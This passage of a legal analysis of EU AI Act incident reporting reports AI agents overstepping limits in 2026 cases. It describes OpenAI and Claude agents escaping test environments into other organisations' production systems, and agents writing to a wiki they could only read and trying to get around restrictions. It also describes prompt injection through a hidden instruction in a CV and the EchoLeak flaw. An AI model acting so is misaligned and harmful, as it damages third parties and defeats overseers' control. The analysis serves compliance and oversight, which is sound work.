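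The draft's exclusion for users' unexpected errors does not help the provider much either, because the attacker was not a user and the employer was using the assistant as intended. Even if the planted CV counts as misuse of the system, that misuse was probably reasonably foreseeable, since hidden instructions in CVs will be a well-known trick by 2028. Article 3(13), which *Regulating AI Agents* quotes, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse to include use that results from foreseeable human behaviour.

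Commentators have tended to accept that an attack can lead to a reportable incident. *Cybersecurity of AI medical devices* (2023), which analysed the Commission's original proposal for the Act, discussed an adversary who causes a misdiagnosis by tampering with patient data. It concluded that the event could be relevant under the proposal because the patient's health seriously deteriorated. In a paper on attacks on AI agents, Pustozerova and colleagues cite Article 73 as an existing legal requirement for structured incident reporting, and they list privacy leakage among model failures.

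A high-risk system can leak data without any failure of its AI. If a thief logs in with a recruiter's stolen password and downloads 12,000 records with the ordinary export button, the assistant has performed as intended. If an intruder copies a backup from the hosting company's server, the harm would have happened without the assistant. Both are personal data breaches under the GDPR, but an Article 73 report would be hard to justify. It is less clear whether a report would be justified if the thief asks the assistant to find the most damaging records and it complies, because the assistant made the theft quicker but also did what an apparently authorised user asked.

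A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, is an example of a weakness that had not yet become an incident. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how an outsider could use the flaw to extract sensitive data from a user's Copilot session without the user clicking on anything. The method got past several defences, including Microsoft's filter for planted instructions. Researchers at Aim Labs disclosed the flaw in June 2025, and analysts found no sign that anyone had used it in a real attack.

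A flaw of this type is not a serious incident on either reading until someone exploits it, because none of the four outcomes has occurred. Even then, Article 73 would not apply to Copilot's ordinary office work, which is not a high-risk use. But if a personnel department used Copilot to rank applicants, it would become the provider of a high-risk system. If an attacker then extracted the applicants' files, the department would have to file any required report, although only Microsoft could fix the flaw.

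### Whether a leak infringes the GDPR

Under the GDPR, a leak is a "personal data breach", but a leak does not by itself mean that anyone has breached the GDPR. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), case C-340/21. Porcedda (2024) describes it as the Court's first judgment on data breaches and cybercrime in the context of the GDPR.

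In July 2019 the media reported that attackers had broken into the computer system of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and published personal data from it online. The attack affected more than six million people. One of them sued the agency for 1,000 leva, about €510, because she feared someone would misuse her data. Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice whether the leak was enough to show that the agency's security was inadequate.

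The Court held that a data leak does not by itself prove that the controller's security measures were inadequate. Articles 24 and 32 of the GDPR require measures appropriate to the risk, not measures that prevent every leak, so the controller must have a chance to show that its measures were good enough. National courts must first identify the risks of a breach and the possible consequences for people, then examine whether the measures suited those risks, given the state of the art and the cost. They must look at how the measures worked in practice as well as what the controller planned.

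The ruling excludes the simplest version of the broad reading, in which every leak of personal data is automatically a serious incident. Point (c) requires an infringement of obligations, and a leak can happen without one. If an attacker defeats excellent security with a method nobody could have foreseen, there may be no breach of the GDPR's security duties, and the provider may have nothing to report under point (c). This is odd for an early warning system, because authorities would probably most like to hear about that kind of attack.

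But the same judgment also supports the broad reading, because the Court of Justice of the European Union placed the burden of proof on the controller. The Court called this a rule of general application, so the agency had to prove that its security was appropriate. Article 73 contains no such rule. Still, a provider can hardly assure the authority that nobody infringed the GDPR if neither the provider nor the employer could prove that in court. The provider must also decide within 15 days whether to report, long before a data protection authority is likely to reach a finding.

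The provider may also have to judge whether its customer has infringed the GDPR. If the employer runs the assistant on its own servers, the provider might not process the applicants' data, and any infringement would be the employer's. Point (c) does not specify whose infringement counts. In the draft's recruitment example, the hiring organisation acts on the system's discriminatory output, so the provider cannot safely assume that only its own infringements count.

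Under Article 3(49), the incident must also lead to the infringement. On what seems the more natural reading, a leak meets this requirement. Article 5(1)(f) governs how a company processes data, and when the assistant sends 12,000 records to a stranger, it processes them without appropriate security at that moment, so the incident brings about a new infringement. A court could read the provision more narrowly and find that the infringement caused the incident, because the weak security existed before the leak and made it possible.

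A leak might also count as a serious incident because of what the attacker does. An outsider who keeps and exploits the stolen records is processing personal data without a lawful basis, which infringes the GDPR if it applies to him. On this argument, the leak indirectly leads to an infringement even when the provider and the employer did everything right. The wording of point (c) allows this reading, but none of the draft's examples involves an outsider's wrongdoing, and relying on it would be risky for an authority.

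### How grave or large the infringement must be

Point (c) of Article 3(49) is the only listed outcome without the word "serious", but the European Commission's draft guidance in effect adds that requirement. The OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, which the Commission reproduces in a footnote, does require a "serious" violation of human rights or a "serious" breach of obligations. The Commission also argues that Article 73 concerns only serious incidents, which is slightly circular because Article 3(49) defines that term. Even so, a court might hesitate to put one misdirected e-mail in the same category as a death.

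In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite*, the Court of Justice of the European Union restated that national law may not limit the GDPR's right to compensation for "non-material damage", such as distress, to damage of a certain seriousness. It also held that a well-founded fear of misuse can be damage, and that the legislature meant to include the mere loss of control over one's data. Someone who reads "serious incident" broadly can argue from this that the Court does not add thresholds the legislature left out, and that a leak harms people before anyone misuses their data. The comparison is limited because the Court was protecting victims' right to compensation, and the GDPR's compensation rule does not use the word "serious".

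Even if some threshold of gravity is justified, it need not depend on how many people are affected. A leak that reveals one applicant's psychiatric history may do more damage than a leak of 10,000 work e-mail addresses. AFME complained that the draft refers to large-scale infringements in one place but seems to include single incidents elsewhere, and asked for objective criteria like the 5% figure for damage to property. In its consultation questionnaire, the Commission asked for examples of infringements that are and are not large in scale, so it had evidently not settled the boundary.

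*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) argues that companies cannot test point (c) in practice, because they would have to map every relevant obligation, decide what infringes each one, and translate this into signs observable in their own data. The paper contrasts this with the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on IT risks in finance, whose thresholds include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours' duration, and effects in at least two Member States.

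These figures would not remove every dispute in the case of the recruitment assistant. The 12,000 applicants are far fewer than 100,000. They would be 30% of the employer's database if it held 40,000 people, but only 2% of the people held by all the provider's customers if that total were 600,000. The provider would prefer the larger total. Even a few records would meet the geographical test if they came from applicants in two Member States.

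Some requirement of seriousness will probably survive, because it fits the other three outcomes and the purpose of the report. The requirement of large scale in every case is less likely to survive, since it has no basis in the Act's wording. Until a court decides, national authorities are likely to follow the Commission's text, which is still a draft.

### The recruitment assistant and four variants

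In the original example, the provider does poorly on the GDPR's two-stage test because it released version 1.1 without reassessing the risks or repeating its penetration test. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) identifies the need to restrict an agent's permissions outside the language model as a specific compliance challenge, so by 2028 an investigator could reasonably regard such restrictions as state of the art. The provider had none for the database lookup.

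The provider, the employer or both therefore probably infringed the GDPR's security duties. The table assumes the same for each variant in which data leaks.

| What happened | Narrow reading | Draft guidance | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 records reach an attacker | No report without further harm | Report likely, if 12,000 is "large scale" | Report |
| 12 records reach an attacker | No report without further harm | No report | Report |
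| Health data of 12 applicants reach an attacker | No report without further harm | Probably no report | Report |
| A rejected applicant receives a list of 300 candidates, with no attacker involved | No report without further harm | Doubtful | Report |
| The provider blocks the e-mail before it leaves | No report | No report | No report |

The provider should report the leak of the 12,000 records. The draft's examples of point (c) do not include a leak, but a stranger now has the CVs, contact details and scores of 12,000 people, who can do little to get them back. An unnecessary report takes some work, but the draft form lets the provider withdraw it. A report does create a written record that applicants' lawyers might want. The form states that a report is not an admission that the system failed or contributed to the incident, but this does not clearly cover an infringement of the GDPR,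 so the provider should describe the facts and avoid legal conclusions.

The broad reading could also shorten the provider's reporting deadline from 15 days to two. A leak that affects applicants in several Member States may be a widespread infringement, since the GDPR protects individuals and the applicants share an interest in the security of the database. It is uncertain whether that interest counts as "collective", and the same uncertainty arises with discrimination.

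The choice between the readings matters most when a leak involves 12 records. The assistant has the same weakness as in a larger leak, and an authority that learned of it could protect everyone else whose records the system holds. But the draft's scale test would keep the leak out of Article 73 reporting, because it counts the people already harmed rather than those at risk.

The draft's threshold is harder to defend when the leak includes health data. A CV or an applicant's question may mention a disability or a long illness, which the GDPR specially protects. The interference with each person's rights is plainly significant, but a leak affecting 12 people is not large-scale. If the disclosure causes one of them a psychological illness so severe that they cannot carry on daily life, it counts as serious harm to health under point (a). The provider must then report it even on the narrow reading,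 because one victim is enough.

A malfunction is easier to show here than in an attack, because nobody tricked the assistant into attaching the ranked list. The ruling in the Bulgarian case concerned outsiders, but its reasoning should apply to accidents too, since the GDPR does not claim to eliminate either accidents or attacks. The provider would still have to explain why a reply to one applicant could draw on 299 other records. The harm is probably milder than in an attack, because the employer knows who received the list and can ask her to delete it.

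If a recruiter's confirmation step stops the e-mail, no outsider receives anything, and the event is a near miss. It is also a near miss if the message fails by luck, for example because the attacker mistyped his address and no such mailbox exists. The assistant's security was no better than in the original example, and the provider may well have infringed Article 32 of the GDPR all along. But the incident did not lead to that infringement, so Article 73 does not require a report. The case is different if the message reached the attacker, even if he promises that he has deleted it, because the disclosure has already taken place.

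### Trade secrets, passwords and model weights

The GDPR covers only information that relates to an identifiable person, so the broad reading's main argument does not extend to other information. If the hidden instruction makes the assistant send out the employer's unpublished plan to open a factory, the most obvious ground for treating the leak as a serious incident is point (d), serious harm to property.

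The draft's test for property harm is whether the owner can still use the property for its purpose. This fits physical damage better than stolen secrets, since the employer can still build its factory after the plan leaks. A competitor who learns the plan may destroy much of its commercial value, but the draft does not treat loss of value as decisive, and its guide figure of 5% of the purchase price cannot be applied to a secret that nobody bought. Under the draft, a stolen trade secret is probably not a serious incident.

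*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares the OECD's definition of an AI incident with the EU's. The OECD's includes breaches of laws that protect intellectual property rights, while point (c) of the EU's refers only to fundamental rights. One could argue that intellectual property is also a fundamental right in the EU, because Article 17 of the Charter protects it. This argument is plausible for patents and copyright but weaker for trade secrets, which EU law protects against unlawful acquisition and use without giving their holder an exclusive right. Even if a court accepted it, one company's loss would be unlikely to meet the draft's requirement of large scale.

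A recruiter's login details are personal data, so leaking them raises the same questions as leaking CVs. The password to a shared mail server usually is not personal data, and leaking it causes none of the four outcomes until somebody uses it. If a water company uses the assistant, however, the leaked files could include the password to its pump controls. If an intruder then uses that password to wreck pumps for which no replacement is readily available, the leak has indirectly led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may have to report within two days of learning of the damage, but Article 73 did not require it to report the leaked password before the damage occurred.

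An attacker who copies a hospital's records leaves the originals in place, so the theft does not meet the draft's test of irreversibility. If the attacker then deletes the originals and every backup, the attack probably causes a reportable disruption.

The theft of model weights, the numerical values that a model learns in training, mainly hurts the company that trained the model. The recruitment assistant's provider does not hold the weights of its licensed language model, but a competitor with its own scoring model could have its weights stolen. The model would keep working, so the theft would fail the property test, as the theft of trade secrets does. A thief could use the weights to rehearse attacks in private, and if one of those attacks later exposed applicants' records, that leak, rather than the theft, would be the possible serious incident. But if the model has retained personal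 data from its training set and someone can extract it from the stolen weights, the theft may also be a personal data breach, and the arguments about point (c) apply in full.

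## What the AI incidents of 2026 show

No provider has yet had to report an incident under Article 73, so no decisions on high-risk systems show how broadly the definition of a serious incident applies. But the same definition already applies under Article 55(1)(c) of the Act, which requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the most capable general models, to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". In 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, had to decide whether the conduct of their own AI agents was reportable. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running commands or visiting websites.

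### The duty that already applies

The obligations for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The AI Office could enforce these obligations only from 2 August 2026. Providers therefore owed reports when OpenAI's agents misbehaved between May and July 2026, but the AI Office could not yet fine them. A provider that had still not reported a serious incident by the start of August was arguably in continuing breach.

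Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one involving an AI system, but Article 55 binds providers of models, and a model alone is not a system. The difference hardly matters for agents because, as the European Commission explains, an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is itself an AI system, so both sets of rules apply. It matters more if a thief copies a model's weights from a server, because this can happen without any AI system malfunctioning.

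### The Code of Practice

Article 55 sets no deadline in days for reporting a serious incident. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which 13 independent experts drafted for the AI Office, sets such deadlines for the companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary, but according to the European Commission, enforcement against signatories focuses on whether they keep to the Code.

Commitment 9 of the Code's safety and security chapter covers serious incidents. According to act legal, the initial report gives the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence, the provider's response and any recommendation to the authorities. A root cause analysis can follow later and must describe the model outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that produced them and any safeguard that failed.

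| | Code of Practice (models with systemic risk) | Article 73 (high-risk systems) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and exfiltration of model weights | 5 days | No such category |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 for a widespread infringement |
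| Updates | Every four weeks until the incident is resolved | No fixed interval |
| Final report | Within 60 days of resolution | No fixed date |

The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Act legal would have expected the template to include a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The draft form for high-risk systems has that field but, unlike the Code, does not require the provider to name the underlying general-purpose model.

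The Code also covers near misses, a term the Act does not use. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds the term in three of the Code's measures. Signatories must use information about near misses to identify systemic risks. They must reassess their safety framework if near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable, and near misses can be grounds for updating the report they keep on each model. Act legal's summary describes a fourth use, in the reporting commitment. A report on a serious incident must include patterns from the provider's monitoring that are reasonably likely to be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. According to that summary, a signatory does not have to report a near miss unconnected to a serious incident.

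### Whether the Code can help interpret Article 73

The Code treats a serious cybersecurity breach as a serious incident, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the Member States, judged the Code adequate. Articles 55 and 73 use the same definition of a serious incident. Someone who thinks personal data leaks are normally reportable under Article 73 can therefore argue that the Commission has already accepted breaches as serious incidents.

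This argument is weaker than it seems, because a voluntary code can ask for more than the law does and still be adequate, as long as a provider can meet its duties by following it. The Code's separate line for breaches even suggests that its drafters doubted whether the four outcomes in Article 3(49) covered breaches. The line could instead be read as only shortening the deadline for breaches that also lead to one of those outcomes, but then the theft of weights, the Code's own example, would mostly go unreported, since a stolen copy harms nobody until someone uses it.

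The Code also addresses a different danger, which is that someone who steals the weights of a leading general-purpose model can strip out its safeguards and use it to attack others. The authorities therefore need to know about such a theft within days. Someone who steals a CV-scoring model gains only the ability to score CVs. The draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover general-purpose models with systemic risk, as A&O Shearman notes, so the Commission has not tried to align the two regimes.

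The Code is more helpful on whether an attack can be an "incident" at all, because it lists cyberattacks among serious incidents. A provider that claims it had no incident because its system was only the victim of a crime would have to explain why the Commission approved a code with that list. The provider could still argue that the attack led to none of the four outcomes.

### Hugging Face and the Anthropic tests

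On 9 July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a report by the German technology site Hardwareluxx, an agent got out of the test environment and onto the internet. OpenAI's agents then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find material related to the test. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions.

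EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reports that the incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced model that OpenAI had not yet released. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous activity. On 23 July, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had notified the Commission. He gave no details, so it is unclear whether OpenAI met the Code's five-day limit, which depends on when the company became aware of the breach.

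Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and, according to Hardwareluxx, found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to the production systems of three other organisations. A configuration error had left the supposedly closed test environments connected to the internet, and the organisations' access controls were weak or missing. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

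### DseWiki and RubyGems

Outsiders uncovered the other two cases. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers, as a message board. According to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026), four security researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents. The agents stored results there, exchanged links and answers, and left hints for later agents. Some tried to get around their own restrictions or exploit weaknesses in the site.

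The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* reports that the agents had permission to read the site but not to change it, and puts the number of messages at about 18,000. According to Bénin Web TV's *OpenAI : l'UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné*, OpenAI acknowledged that agents had used wikis as improvised message boards but disputed some of the researchers' interpretations.

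Press reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported the DseWiki case. On 7 September Regnier said that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, and most outlets took him to mean a report on DseWiki. He did not say when it had arrived. On 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had not reported the German case. Infobae's quotation from Regnier does not name the incident, so he may have been referring to the report on Hugging Face. But he was answering questions about DseWiki, which makes the majority's reading somewhat more likely.

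There is better evidence in the fourth case that the company filed no report. Security researchers said on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May, and had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report.

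GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, the AI companies, firms that agents had breached, and government evaluators. A reporting duty can work even if the public never sees the reports, but the Commission was sometimes no better informed. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, as saying in November that her staff had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies themselves do not always know what their agents are doing.

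### The AI Office's first enforcement steps

On 24 August, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, the AI Office sent providers of general-purpose models its first formal requests for information. By 1 September the Commission had confirmed sending requests to more than 30 providers. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, also notes that the Office opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. A whistleblower could alert the Office to an incident that a company has decided not to report.

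OpenAI and Anthropic had both handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). This fits the approach the AI Office had announced, which CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes as relying on technical dialogue with companies and using formal powers when dialogue falls short.

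On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies more specific questions. Virkkunen told ECO that the office wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe and which models had caused them. She confirmed that both companies had filed incident reports but said that the Commission lacked an overall picture.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December but might wait until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

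Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the office's escalating powers. The Commission can request documents and information under Article 91, evaluate a model itself under Article 92, and ask the provider under Article 93 to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and also apply to incomplete or misleading answers to a request.

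### Whether the Act applies to a model that escapes from a test

Article 2(8) excludes from the Act any research, testing or development activity on AI systems or models before they are on the market or in service. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic were running tests when their models reached other organisations, so they can argue that the Act did not apply.

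Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, made this argument to Euronews, saying that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it was a stretch to treat an agent as having gone into service because it escaped, and said that the legislature had never envisaged the problem. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reproduces his comments.

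An unnamed Commission official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. The official cited Hugging Face as an example. Euronews noted that the company operates worldwide and that the incident affected EU customers. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

The comparison makes sense as policy, but the AI Act's text gives it little direct support. "Placing on the market" means first supplying a model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and OpenAI did not supply anything to Hugging Face. "Testing in real-world conditions" also fits poorly, because Article 3(57) defines it as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather reliable data and check compliance, and OpenAI had planned no such test.

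Article 55(1)(b) gives the Commission a better argument. It requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of their models, as well as from their sale and use. A company that let agents without safeguards reach the internet may have failed in that duty whether or not the Act covers the test itself. Bloomberg's sources similarly say that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The companies can answer that Article 2(8) excludes development before release from the whole Act, and that "development" in Article 55 refers to further work on a model already on the market.

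The exclusion may not apply in OpenAI's case anyway. EFE describes only one of the two models as unreleased, which suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market. If so, OpenAI tested that model after its release, and the plain wording of Article 2(8) does not cover OpenAI's work with it. The Commission would find it much harder to pursue a future escape that involved only an unreleased model.

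*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) likewise argues that the Hugging Face case was reportable but that future incidents may not be. This matters because companies test their newest and most capable models before release, when Article 2(8) gives companies the most protection from the Act.

### Whether the incidents were serious

Even if the Act applies, an event is reportable only if it leads to one of the four outcomes. The Hugging Face intrusion caused no known death or injury and did not disrupt critical infrastructure. If the agents reached personal data, the intrusion could have infringed data protection obligations, and it would be reportable if a leak alone can be a serious incident. But Hardwareluxx reports that other customers' models and datasets were unaffected. Property damage is hard to establish under the Commission's draft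 test because Hugging Face could still use its systems.

The Code, which OpenAI signed in 2025, is clearer. It lists serious cybersecurity breaches among reportable incidents, and a break-in at another company's production systems is a cyberattack in the ordinary sense. OpenAI therefore had a good reason to notify the Commission even if Article 3(49) did not require it, so the notification is little evidence of whether the company thought the incident met the legal definition.

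DseWiki is a weaker case. Hennis, who writes for the advisory firm Future Prep, concluded in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (2026) that the episode did not meet the definition of a serious incident. Nobody died, infrastructure kept running, and no published account points to an infringement of fundamental rights. Messages on a largely dormant wiki also fall far short of serious harm to property.

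After the Commission confirmed a filing, Hennis asked why OpenAI would report an event that it might not have had to report. Part of the reason may be that, under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. OpenAI had also just acknowledged that the industry needed to be more open about unintended behaviour, and a narrow reading of the law would have been hard to reconcile with that statement. Hennis adds that the Code suggests monitoring public forums after release, which might have revealed the agents' activity earlier.

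The RubyGems incident is even harder to classify. OpenAI says the agents did nothing harmful. The researchers say the agents tried to exploit a flaw, but a failed attempt leads to none of the four outcomes. Euractiv's headline presents the missing report as a breach of EU rules, though the article says the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be. Based on the facts reported so far, OpenAI probably did not have to file a report.

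The dispute over whether OpenAI reported DseWiki affects what these decisions show about its reporting threshold. If Euractiv is right that OpenAI reported neither DseWiki nor RubyGems, the company seems to have reported only a successful break-in. That would be a consistent but narrow threshold, and Euractiv suspects a restrictive interpretation. If OpenAI did report DseWiki, its choices are hard to reconcile, since the alleged conduct at RubyGems sounds at least as serious as filling a wiki with messages. The company may have become more cautious once the press was asking questions.

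The Commission has not explained its threshold for these cases. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies must always report "if there is an incident", which is broader than the Act's duty to report serious ones. Regnier warned that a report is more than a formality and must be precise about the measures the provider intends to take. Neither said which of the four outcomes the Commission has in mind. If the Commission opens proceedings and a company challenges the result in court, the judges may have to interpret Article 3(49), and their interpretation would also apply to Article 73.

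### What carries over to high-risk systems

The 2026 cases suggest that an AI system can have an incident without anyone attacking it. Nobody tricked OpenAI's agents into using DseWiki, but the Commission still regarded the case as one of AI systems going out of control. The recruitment assistant that attaches a list of 300 candidates to a reply without being asked has failed in a similar way.

Detecting incidents may be a bigger problem than defining them. OpenAI's agents used DseWiki for more than seven weeks, and Anthropic found its three incidents only when it reviewed old test runs. After the leak of 6 March 2028, the assistant's provider should likewise search every customer's logs for e-mails of the same type. If it discovers on Monday 20 March that the assistant leaked another employer's records in February, it has a second possible incident. On the view that the 15 days run from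 the provider's awareness, the deadline for that one would be 4 April.

The Code lets signatories group similar incidents in one report if they meet the deadline for the earliest one. Article 73 has no such rule, but the provider could reasonably add the second leak to a follow-up report on the first, as long as it does so before 4 April and reports to the authorities of every country concerned. The search can go back only as far as each employer's logs, which may cover no more than six months.

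OpenAI and Anthropic informed the Commission before disclosing the incidents publicly and now face possible proceedings, while no sanction is known to have followed from the missing RubyGems report. These outcomes do not show that silence is safer, because the planned proceedings appear to concern how the companies contained their models and assessed the risks, and the companies could not have kept those failures secret for long. Hugging Face had its own records of the attack, just as the employer in the example has its own record of the leaked e-mail and its own duty to tell the authorities.

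Other features of these cases do not apply to high-risk systems. A high-risk provider has no five-day limit for reporting cybersecurity breaches and no commitment to draw on near misses in its reports, though recording them would be sensible for its risk management under Article 9. Most high-risk providers will also report to national authorities that have never handled such a case, while the AI Office now has several months' experience with a few dozen companies. GovAI notes that the EU rules for general-purpose models do not require an independent external investigation. Article 73 does not require one either.

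Article 2(8) also applies to high-risk systems, but its effect is different. The Commission can rely on the word "development" in Article 55 to reach a general-purpose model before release, whereas Article 73 covers only high-risk systems "placed on the Union market". Suppose the assistant's provider builds an entirely new tool for choosing whom to promote and tests it in its own offices on copies of real personnel files. If the tool e-mailed those files to a stranger, the provider would not have to report the leak under Article 73. It would have to report serious incidents if it tested the tool on actual employees in real-world conditions.

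An unreleased version of a product already on sale falls between these two cases. Version 1.2 of the assistant might leak real applicants' records during an internal test in June 2028, while employers are still using version 1.1. The provider could argue that version 1.2 is a separate system that has not reached the market. An authority could answer that the recruitment assistant has been on the market since January and that version 1.2 is only an update. That answer is stronger for a minor update than for a redesign that would need a new conformity assessment. Either way, the provider should check whether version 1.1 has the same weakness, because a leak from that version would clearly fall under Article 73.

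## Which other reporting duties a data leak sets off

Article 73 rarely sets the first deadline after a data leak. The GDPR gives the employer 72 hours to report the recruitment assistant's leak, while the AI Act gives the provider up to 15 days, if it requires a report. Other EU laws set limits of 24 hours or less for certain companies and products.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Trigger | Deadline |
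|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Controller | Data protection authority | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours |
| GDPR, Article 34 | Controller | The people concerned | Breach likely to put them at high risk | Without undue delay |
| NIS2 Directive | Essential and important entities | National incident response team or other competent authority | Significant incident | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later |
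| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer of hardware or software | National incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Actively exploited vulnerability or severe security incident | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report later |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial entity | Its financial supervisor | Major IT-related incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and normally within 24 hours of awareness; further reports follow |
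| Medical-device regulations | Manufacturer | Medical-device authority | Serious incident with a device | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a serious public health threat |

### The employer's duties under the GDPR

Under the GDPR, companies must generally report a breach to the authority unless it is unlikely to pose a risk to individuals, as Mondaq's *Europe's Digital Omnibus* explains. The 72 hours begin when the controller becomes aware of the breach. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, takes this to mean being reasonably certain that personal data has been compromised. The notice describes what happened, roughly how many people and records are affected, the likely consequences and the response. The employer can send this information in stages.

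The employer has to report the leak because it is the controller. The provider, as its processor, must tell it about a breach without undue delay. The employer already knows about this leak, but if the provider finds a second one in another customer's logs, it must tell that customer, which then has its own 72 hours to report.

Much of what the employer has to write depends on the provider's records of the text the language model received and the commands that followed. Article 28 of the GDPR requires a processor to help with breach notices. An employer would be wise to set a deadline for that help in the contract, because it normally has only 72 hours to notify the regulator.

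Under Article 34 of the GDPR, the employer must tell the applicants without undue delay if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. An outsider deliberately stole 12,000 CVs and can use the addresses and employment histories in them for fraud or impersonation, so this duty almost certainly applies. The exceptions do not help the employer much. One covers data that the recipient cannot read, but the assistant sent the records as plain text. Another allows a public announcement when individual messages would take disproportionate effort, but the employer has every applicant's e-mail address.

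The accidental leak of the list of 300 candidates probably creates different duties, because the risk is lower when the employer knows who has the data. The employer may not have to tell the other 299 candidates, but reporting the leak to the authority would still be safer.

### NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act

Under the NIS2 Directive, organisations in listed sectors such as energy, water, health and digital infrastructure, normally from medium size upwards, must report significant incidents. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, serious disruption to the organisation's services, serious financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to other people. An ordinary office employer has no duty under NIS2, but a hospital that uses the assistant to hire nurses does. A leak at the hospital could well be significant because of the harm to applicants.

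The assistant's provider may also fall under NIS2. The directive covers cloud computing services, and its recitals include software sold as a service, although a hiring tool is very different from the rented servers that most people would call a cloud. If the provider is a cloud company, the leak is almost certainly a significant incident under Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690, because that category includes suspected malicious acts that compromise the confidentiality of the data the service processes. Because NIS2 is a directive, the practical details also depend on each country's law and authorities, as Brömme (2026) points out in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*.

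The reporting rules of the Cyber Resilience Act have applied since 11 September 2026, more than a year before its main obligations take effect (Springlex, *Article 71 Entry into force and application*, 2024). ENISA's reporting platform went live in time for that date (Markovic, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, 2026). After a wave of cyberattacks on refrigeration systems in early November, EU agencies reminded manufacturers of their duty to report (WAM, *EU urges action to counter cyberattacks targeting refrigeration systems*, 2026).

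Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must report a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, even if the attack has led to none of the AI Act's four outcomes. A flaw could therefore be reportable under that law while counting only as a near miss under Article 73 of the AI Act. The final report on an exploited vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix becomes available, and the final report on a severe incident is due a month after the notification. A tool sold purely as a web service probably falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act, but the assistant's provider would have to reconsider this if it also sold a program that recruiters install on their computers.

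### DORA and the medical-device rules

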